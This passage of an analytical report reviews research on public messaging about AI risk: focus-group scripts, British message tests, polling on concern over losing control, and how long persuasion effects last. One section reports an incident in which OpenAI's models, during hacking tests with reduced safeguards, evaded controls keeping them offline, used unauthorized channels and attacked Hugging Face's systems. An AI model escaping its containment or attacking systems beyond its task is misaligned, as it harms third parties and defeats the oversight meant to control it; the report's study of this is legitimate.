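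In round one, the script supported its warnings with statements from AI executives, and conservatives were unconvinced. For round two, Engagious replaced those statements with a real incident in which OpenAI's models hacked another company. Engagious reports that participants then found catastrophe plausible.

OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident on 21 July, a week before the first session. The rounds therefore compare a script without the incident to a script with it, not public opinion before and after the news.

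### From jobs to catastrophe

After both rounds, Engagious recommended a script in four parts:

1. Present problems: lost jobs, data centers, harm to children, loss of privacy and the feeling that AI is dehumanizing.
2. Emerging problems: the hacking incident.
3. Future problems: people using AI to cause a catastrophe, people using it to control others, and AI threatening humans by itself.
4. Proposed rules: six specific measures for the government to take.

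Engagious had expected that it would need to start with familiar harms to earn people's trust, and could then use that trust to introduce catastrophe. In round one, conservatives heard about familiar harms first and still doubted the warnings that followed, which suggests that this opening isn't enough. Engagious doesn't report trying a script that opened with catastrophe, so it's unclear whether starting with familiar harms helped a little or not at all.

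The future problems also include both catastrophe and possible extinction. Engagious reports how people reacted to "catastrophic risks" in general, so its findings can't show whether anyone came to believe AI might cause extinction.

### Warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei

The executives in round one were Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic. The script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because the people who build the technology do. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

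Engagious doesn't explain the difference. Party loyalty alone seems unlikely to account for it, since Musk was one of Donald Trump's most prominent supporters in the 2024 election. Conservatives may have suspected the executives of exaggerating to make their products sound powerful, or wondered why anyone who believed such a warning would keep building the technology. The script used all three names together, so dislike of one could have weakened the whole argument.

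To tell whether people distrust the messenger or disbelieve the message, a researcher would have to attribute the same words to different speakers, as with the Existential Risk Observatory's news items. In AI Impacts' poll, an appeal to expert opinion also lowered estimates of the risk, though perhaps because of the number quoted.

Researchers need far more participants to show that a messenger works better on liberals than on conservatives than to show that the messenger works at all. Suppose a researcher plays the executives' warnings to a random half of the participants and then asks everyone whether catastrophe is plausible. The researcher needs about 780 participants in total for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point effect, and about 3,140 for the same chance of detecting that the effect is 10 points larger among liberals than among conservatives.

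The number is four times as large because each side supplies only half the sample, which doubles the variance of its estimated effect, and subtracting one estimate from the other doubles the variance again. Few focus groups come close to that size, so the political difference in round one is weak evidence about Americans in general, though it is worth testing in a larger study.

### The Hugging Face incident

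OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that during internal cybersecurity tests in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into parts of the company's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The models, which were running with reduced safeguards, got around controls meant to keep them off the internet, communicated through unauthorized channels, and exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure.

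Engagious turned the incident into a simple story for round two and says the story had "a sizable persuasive effect". Most participants had not heard of the incident before their session, and many were horrified. Engagious had not foreseen that it would need an example to support its warnings, which had sounded like conjecture in July.

The story may have worked because it countered the common assumption that someone could just switch off a dangerous AI system. An account of models escaping their test environment and hacking another company makes that assumption look less plausible, whereas a warning from an executive only adds another opinion. The small experiment on AI-only social networks also fits this explanation.

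The incident shows that AI systems can get around their controls and do serious things nobody asked for, but not that they could kill everyone or would want to. The models were also taking a hacking test with reduced safeguards. A campaign that leaves this out may frighten people more in the short term, but it risks losing their trust when they find out. Engagious could test whether the story still persuades people when it includes that context.

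Participants can't have heard the full story, because OpenAI and two outside research organizations published their technical findings on 26 August (Forlini, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 2026), six days after the last session. One of those organizations, METR, found that about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days (Washington Examiner, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, 2026). People had previously thought that only one or two were involved. A script written now could include more alarming details, although "700 agents" may mean little to someone who doesn't know what an agent is.

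### Other explanations for the change

The difference between the rounds is suggestive, but Engagious didn't randomly assign people to the two scripts. The people who came in August may already have been more worried about AI, or more willing to believe a frightening story.

Engagious also changed several parts of the script at once. Removing the executives might have made catastrophe more plausible to conservatives even if nothing had replaced them. The new line about science fiction may have made skeptics feel that their doubts were being taken seriously. Among the present problems, Engagious replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanizing. The new claim scored much better, especially with liberals, so participants may have been more receptive when the script reached catastrophe.

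News coverage also continued between the rounds. On 29 July, OpenAI announced that outside researchers would help assess how its models had behaved. Most participants in round two said they didn't know about the incident, which weakens the news as an explanation. But people can pick up a general sense that AI is getting out of control without remembering any company's name.

The topline gives no sample size and no dial scores. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that each round had 40 participants, ten in each of four groups. If about half of them found catastrophe plausible, the 95% margin of error for the difference between the rounds would be

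$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{40} + \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{40}} \approx 0.22$$

or 22 percentage points. For conservatives alone, with 20 in each round, it would be 31 points. Opinions that people express in the discussion are less reliable still, because one confident speaker can influence the whole group.

Engagious describes something like a change from mostly skeptical to mostly convinced, which would be larger than those margins. The incident probably helped, but it is not known how much, or whether it would help as much with a more typical audience.

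A randomized version would be fairly easy to run. Engagious has run its dial tests online since 2020, with participants from different regions in the same group. It could randomly assign each person one of four recordings: the executives' warnings, the incident, both or neither. A fifth could present the incident as something that might happen one day. If the true story did better than the hypothetical one, people would be responding to the fact that it happened as well as to its vivid details.

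### Support for rules without fear of catastrophe

The script ended with six proposals:

- the Department of Energy tests AI systems for risks;
- AI companies must report worrying incidents;
- companies must have a "kill switch" to turn off AI in a crisis;
- the United States tightens its export controls on AI chips;
- states can pass their own AI safety laws if Congress does nothing;
- citizens have more say over data centers.

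Engagious found in round one that people supported these measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Someone can want companies to report incidents because they worry about fraud or privacy, and want a say over data centers because one is being built nearby. A campaign for these rules may therefore not need to convince anyone that AI could cause extinction.

If people already backed the rules in July, the Hugging Face story had little room to raise support in August by making catastrophe more plausible. Belief in catastrophe might matter more for how much priority people give the rules, or for whether they support more drastic measures such as an international halt to AI development. Participants gave up nothing by approving the six proposals in a focus group, and they had just heard a series of arguments for them.

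Conservatives grudgingly accepted regulation after hearing the script. In both rounds, they preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general, because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals worried that companies would ignore the rules or that the government would enforce them badly.

Conservatives were also more concerned than liberals about China gaining control of AI chips. Some conservative men feared that American rules would restrain only Americans, but most of those men supported a binding international agreement. This result is useful to campaigners, who might have expected worries about China to turn people against any agreement.

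National polling also suggests that people can want AI to slow down without being pessimistic about its future. In a survey of 6,594 people dated 11 March 2026, Blue Rose Research (2026) found that 57% thought AI was advancing too fast and 2% too slowly. A smaller share, 41%, were pessimistic about its future development, and 44% were optimistic.

Engagious also tested an optimistic script that argued against regulation. Participants doubted its promises about health, food and the economy, and didn't see AI as an "infinitely patient tutor" for children. This is a weak test of how well the safety message would hold up against opposing messages, because an AI company could hire professionals to write a better script, which might promise much less.

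### Five messages in Britain

A British survey tested a more modest case for AI alongside a warning about losing control of it. In Diffusion's *UK AI Compass*, a 2026 report funded by the Minderoo Foundation, people rated five policy messages on a dial from 0 to 100 as they listened, and again afterward. According to the web version, *UK Compass*, YouGov surveyed 2,911 adults between 27 November and 19 December 2025. Weighting reduced the number in the analysis to 2,774. Everyone rated all five messages, in random order.

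| Message | Dial after 10 seconds | Dial at the end | Rating afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make AI companies pay for creators' work | 61.8 | about 74 | 75.4 |
| Give an independent regulator legal powers | 61.4 | 72.2 | 72.7 |
| Give workers and unions a say | 61.9 | 68.8 | 72.2 |
| Keep AI under human control ("Long-term") | 53.9 | 66.1 | 70.4 |
| Support innovation with clear rules | 62.5 | 68.7 | 67.1 |

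The "Long-term" message is mostly about catastrophe. It warns that AI could surpass human intelligence, design biological weapons, enable terrorism and escape our control, and ends, "Get it wrong, and we may not get another chance." It never mentions extinction or future generations. Diffusion sometimes calls it the existential risk message, but the result can't show how people would respond to a warning that everyone will die, or to one about humanity's lost future.

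Diffusion's description of this message as "the argument people do not engage with" is too harsh. In the ratings afterward, it came within 2 points of the message about workers and scored 3 points higher than the message about innovation. Because so many people rated every message, these gaps are probably not due to chance, but they are small on a 100-point scale.

The dial score may have been low because people hadn't yet heard the warnings about weapons and losing control. The message has about 100 words and lasts a little over 40 seconds, so after ten seconds they had heard roughly two sentences, which describe AI as a powerful technology that companies are developing without oversight.

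The other messages opened with something pleasant, such as the culture British artists create or the working people who built the country. From the ten-second mark to the end, the control message gained 12.2 points, compared with 10.8 for the regulator message, 6.9 for the workers message and 6.2 for the innovation message. The control message's weak opening seems to have hurt it more than its frightening content did.

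Diffusion's interpretation of the dial is also inconsistent. Scores for the message about workers fell below 50 in two audience groups when the speaker described corporations replacing British workers. Diffusion takes this as a sign that the message was working, because people disliked the prospect and not the message. But it takes low scores for the warning about losing control of AI as a sign that people felt less concern. A low score could mean either "I don't believe this" or "I hate the thought of this", so neither interpretation is safe without asking people what they meant.

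In April 2026, Diffusion held five online focus groups with 48 people in total, and some of them dismissed the idea of losing control of AI. One woman called it "scaremongering" and compared it to fears about computers failing in the year 2000. Another said "you can just turn it off". The groups met three months before the Hugging Face incident, so Diffusion could now play the same message to new participants, with and without a sentence about the incident. No one could name a credible British voice on AI, which suggests that a real event might be easier for a British campaign to use than a trusted messenger.

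Diffusion concludes that messages do best when they name who is responsible, describe a concrete harm and offer a clear remedy. The copyright message does all three, since it describes American tech firms taking artists' work and demands that they pay for it. The explanation is plausible, but Diffusion derived it from only five messages, which also differ in subject, tone and opening. Diffusion could test it by adding the names of AI companies and a specific law to the control message.

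The British results also support Engagious' finding about rules. The regulator message, a call for powers to test, audit and switch off unsafe systems, doesn't mention catastrophe, but it scored slightly higher than the control message. Diffusion sorted the public into six "mindsets", and the Market Optimists were the only group in which a majority was excited about AI's future. Even among them, the share who called strong AI laws important was 80 points higher than the share who didn't. The gap was only 41 points among the Alarmed Populists, who are almost all worried about AI. They have very little trust in the government, which may be why they were less enthusiastic about laws it would write.

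### Billionaires, America and China

In the same survey, Diffusion randomized the wording of a question about how important it was for the British government to create strong AI laws. The question either ended there, added "rather than relying on technology from the United States", or added "before China does". Mentioning the United States raised net importance by 10 points nationally, and mentioning China raised it by 2.

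Random assignment makes the national comparison fairly reliable, but the additions also change what people are agreeing to. Someone may agree because they want Britain to depend less on American technology, without having a strong view on AI laws. The results for individual mindsets are less certain. Mentioning China lowered the score by 16 points among the Uncertain Middle, but only about 100 people in that mindset would have read each version, so the margin of error is around 25 points.

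The survey also compared two arguments for restraining billionaires and wealthy corporations. The "wealth" argument says they use AI to get richer at the expense of jobs and wages, and the "takeover" argument says they use it to control our lives and the country. Diffusion says the takeover argument did slightly better among the most populist mindsets, but its figures show the reverse for the Alarmed Populists, 91% of whom preferred the wealth argument to a pro-innovation alternative, compared with 85% for the takeover argument. The takeover argument did better among the Pragmatic Sceptics (81% against 77%) and the Market Optimists (42% against 31%).

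The word "takeover" could easily mislead someone who cites these results in a debate about extinction. In Diffusion's argument, billionaires take over using AI. A person who says we are losing control of AI may likewise mean that ordinary people have no say in what companies do with it. To find out whether the public fears AI systems acting on their own, pollsters need to ask about that directly.

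## How long the effects last

Researchers do not appear to have questioned the same people again days or weeks later in any published test of an AI-risk message. They measured the effects within a single survey or a single evening, so nobody knows how many of the people who became more worried were still worried a week later.

Otto writes that the Existential Risk Observatory did not investigate how long the effects of its December 2022 items lasted, but that in earlier research about half of such effects tended to persist. After the April 2023 round, the group called for studies that track people over time.

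Social Change Lab doesn't seem to have gone back to its British participants either. The funding plan in Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk* includes no follow-up in its design or budget, and the lab mentions none in its own short account of the trial, ZNetwork's *The data center fight is going global*. According to that account, the lab tested 11 arguments rather than the eight it had planned, so at most about 315 people read each one if the groups were equal. The margin of error for comparing two arguments is then about 0.16 points on a five-point scale, instead of the 0.13 estimated earlier for eight groups.

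Kestin and Soares surveyed their Harvard audience only before and after the talk, and Wilson reports no later survey of his readers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a survey in which AI experts saw one of three short texts about AI risk or a control text, and leaves tracking changes over time to future work. Keeping participants was hard even within one sitting, since only 87 of the 111 experts continued past the text to the final third of the survey.

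How long an effect must last depends on the campaign's goal. A signature collected today still counts next month, even if the person has forgotten why they signed, but a campaign that needs votes or regular volunteers needs a change that lasts.

### Evidence from newspaper articles and chatbots

The nearest evidence is indirect, because it comes from experiments on ordinary political questions. Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018), in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, recruited 3,571 Americans (corrected from 3,567 in an *Errata* note) through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They randomly assigned each person to read nothing or one of five real opinion articles, on subjects such as railways, climate and a flat tax. Averaged over the five articles, readers' opinions moved 0.52 standard deviations toward the writer's view.

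The researchers repeated the questions after 10 days, when 84% of participants answered, and after 30 days, when 69% did. Coppock told the World Economic Forum (2018) that the gap between readers and the control group had shrunk by about half after 10 days and changed little after that. If AI-risk messages fade in the same way, a follow-up after two weeks would roughly show the effect after a month.

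People sometimes repeat an answer because they remember giving it, which can make an effect seem to last longer than it does. Coppock and colleagues therefore tried to interfere with that memory by distracting about half of the participants who returned after 10 days.

Conversations with AI systems have also had lasting, though smaller, effects. In an experiment reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults talked to a chatbot that tried to persuade them on a political issue. After a month, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained.

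Persuasive effects were much smaller after a longer delay. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders, including champion debaters, and followed up with participants several months later. The AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points on a 100-point scale to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4.

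| What people experienced | Delay | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|
| A newspaper opinion article | 10 and 30 days | About half |
| A political conversation with GPT-4o | One month | 36% to 42% |
| A political conversation with newer AI systems | Several months | About a seventh |
| A political conversation with a human | Several months | About a twentieth |

The AI systems were still ahead after several months, but their lead had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5. The sample needed to detect a difference grows with the inverse square of its size, so a researcher would need

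$$\left(\frac{5.6}{1.5}\right)^2 \approx 14$$

times as many people to detect the later gap as the immediate one. Two extinction warnings that differ slightly on the day will be almost impossible to tell apart months later.

Hackenburg and colleagues also found that AI raised more than three times as much for Save the Children as professional fundraisers. They could no longer detect an effect on donations after four and a half months.

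Some effects may not fade. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports that a conversation with an AI system made people more willing to admit they might be wrong, and that the effect was the same size 14 days later. But the experiment, with 400 participants, was too small to rule out a loss of about half the effect. It also measured a personal trait rather than a view on a political question.

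In the Observatory's first test, people's average estimate of the chance of extinction from AI rose by 6.8 percentage points. If all of that rise was real, these rates would leave 3.4 points if half the effect faded, or about 1 point if only a seventh lasted.

It is hard to say how long the effects last. People who have never heard the argument that AI could cause human extinction may remember it better than another article on a familiar topic like taxes. But some of the effect may have come only from having AI fresh in mind, and that part would probably fade soon.

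### How dropout can distort a follow-up

Suppose 1,000 people read an extinction warning and 1,000 read nothing. Half of each group are interested in AI and rate their concern at 7 out of 10 on average. The other half are uninterested and rate it at 3, so both groups start with an average of 5. The warning raises its readers' concern by 1 point. A month later, 0.4 points of that increase remain.

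The share of the effect that remains is

$$\text{retention} = \frac{\text{readers' average later} - \text{control average later}}{\text{readers' average at first} - \text{control average at first}}$$

which is 0.4 divided by 1, or 40%, if everyone answers the second survey. Now suppose that only 700 people in each group do. In the control group, 350 of them are interested in AI and 350 aren't. The result depends on which readers come back.

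| Readers who return | Readers' average | Control average | Apparent retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 interested, 350 uninterested | 5.40 | 5.00 | 40% |
| 400 interested, 300 uninterested | 5.69 | 5.00 | 69% |
| 300 interested, 400 uninterested | 5.11 | 5.00 | 11% |

If the warning annoys uninterested people and they ignore the second invitation, the effect seems to persist much more than it did. If the warning upsets people who were already worried and they ignore the invitation, the effect seems to have almost disappeared.

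In all three cases, 70% of each group returned, so comparing return rates would reveal nothing. Coppock and colleagues compared return rates and found no clear difference between their groups. Between 82% and 87% of each group answered after 10 days, and between 66% and 70% after 30 days. This is reassuring, but different kinds of people could still have dropped out of each group.

A better check uses the answers people gave before they read anything. In the second row of the table, the readers who returned had started at 5.29 and the control group at 5.00. Subtracting that 0.29 difference from the later gap of 0.69 gives the true effect of 0.40. The correction would fail if the people most affected by the message were also the most likely to leave, because their earlier answers wouldn't show how much it affected them.

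A control group is even more important in a follow-up than in the original test. If Kestin and Soares had surveyed their audience again in August 2026, they would have measured the effect of the Hugging Face incident along with whatever remained of the talk's effect. News reaches both the people who got the message and the control group, so comparing the two groups largely removes its effect.

The extra surveys needn't cost much. Coppock and colleagues offered $1 for each one, so the 5,449 later responses cost about $5,400 before fees.

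### Concern about losing control of AI

National polls can't replace such follow-ups, because many messages and events act on the public at once. If one campaign reached a tenth of the country and permanently raised those people's concern by 1 point, national concern would rise by 0.1 points and stay there. The same would happen if a new campaign reached a different tenth every month and each raised concern by 1 point for only a few weeks. The polls would therefore look the same whether each campaign's effect was permanent or brief.

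The rise in the share of Americans who name AI as a possible cause of extinction has the same problem. The Existential Risk Observatory repeatedly surveyed the general public but didn't track the people who saw its articles and videos. Many of those who named AI in 2026 may have heard about the risk from the news. The Observatory also overstated the early rise, describing an increase from 6.9% to 12.3% as growth of 178%, when it was 78%.

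Claims about public concern over losing control of AI are even harder to interpret because they conflict. Some campaigners say Seismic found that this concern fell from 67% to 36% in two years, despite the warnings about extinction. But Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work at Seismic, write that polls show it "holding steady" at around 60%.

For the steady figure, Seismic cites a 2023 survey by a British government department and its own June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. It doesn't quote either question or say whether the two surveys asked the same thing. If the questions differed, similar percentages are weak evidence that opinion stayed the same.

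The evidence for the fall is weaker. Campaigners cite a Seismic survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries, a description that matches the June 2025 survey, but they don't give the question wording or a source for the 67%. A survey done once can't show a change over two years, so the earlier figure presumably came from a different survey. With about 2,000 people per country, chance could explain only a few points of a 31-point drop, so either opinion changed a great deal or the two figures measure different things.

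The second explanation is easy to believe, since a small change in how pollsters count answers can produce a drop of this size. For *People worry about losing human oversight of AI* (2025), Verasight asked 1,509 American adults between 30 July and 4 August 2025 how concerned they were about the "loss of human oversight in AI use".

| Answers counted as "concerned" | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| Extremely | 31% |
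| Extremely or very | 58% |
| Extremely, very or somewhat | 85% |

If an analyst counted the top two answers one year and only the top answer the next, reported concern would fall from 58% to 31% even if nobody had changed their mind. The wording matters too, because "loss of human oversight" could mean a superintelligent system that nobody can stop or a bank that lets software reject loans without a person checking.

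The drop from 67% to 36% isn't good evidence that extinction warnings fail until someone publishes the two questions side by side. Even a real drop wouldn't show that the warnings wear off. The people who heard them might still be worried, while everyone else became less worried as they got used to chatbots.

### The Pulse survey

Rethink Priorities has a better-matched series because it has asked American adults the same question about worry several times. It asked in April and June 2023 and in the first two waves of its Pulse survey (July to September 2024 and February to April 2025). The second wave had about 5,600 respondents, and the researchers adjusted the results to match the adult population.

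Worry about AI's effects rose between 2023 and 2024, then almost leveled off. An estimated 68% of adults worried "only a little bit" or not at all in June 2023, compared with 56% by early 2025. Between the two Pulse waves, the share who worried "only a little bit" fell from 41% to 37%, and the share who worried "a fair amount" rose from 27% to 29%.

Rethink Priorities also compare the waves using the probability of superiority, as in their label tests, where 50% means no change. For worry in early 2025, the figure was 59% compared with April 2023, 57% compared with June 2023 and 51% compared with the first Pulse wave. They explain the first two figures as the share of adults who would report more worry in 2025 than they would have in 2023, but the waves surveyed different people, so the results can't show how many individuals became more worried.

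About half of the second wave's respondents also rated statements about AI from −3 (disagree) to +3 (agree). The statement that AI poses significant danger averaged 1.2, almost the same as in 2024, and a statement of concern about biased algorithms and privacy averaged 1.4. People who agreed with one statement also tended to agree with the other, which fits the Zurich finding that concern about extinction doesn't consistently displace concern about present harms.

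Pulse therefore shows no sign of a collapse in worry like the one campaigners attribute to Seismic. Worry about loss of control could still have collapsed, since someone who worries about AI "a fair amount" may be thinking of their job. The second wave also ended in April 2025, more than a year before the Hugging Face incident, and Rethink Priorities expected that a major event involving AI could change how much people worry.
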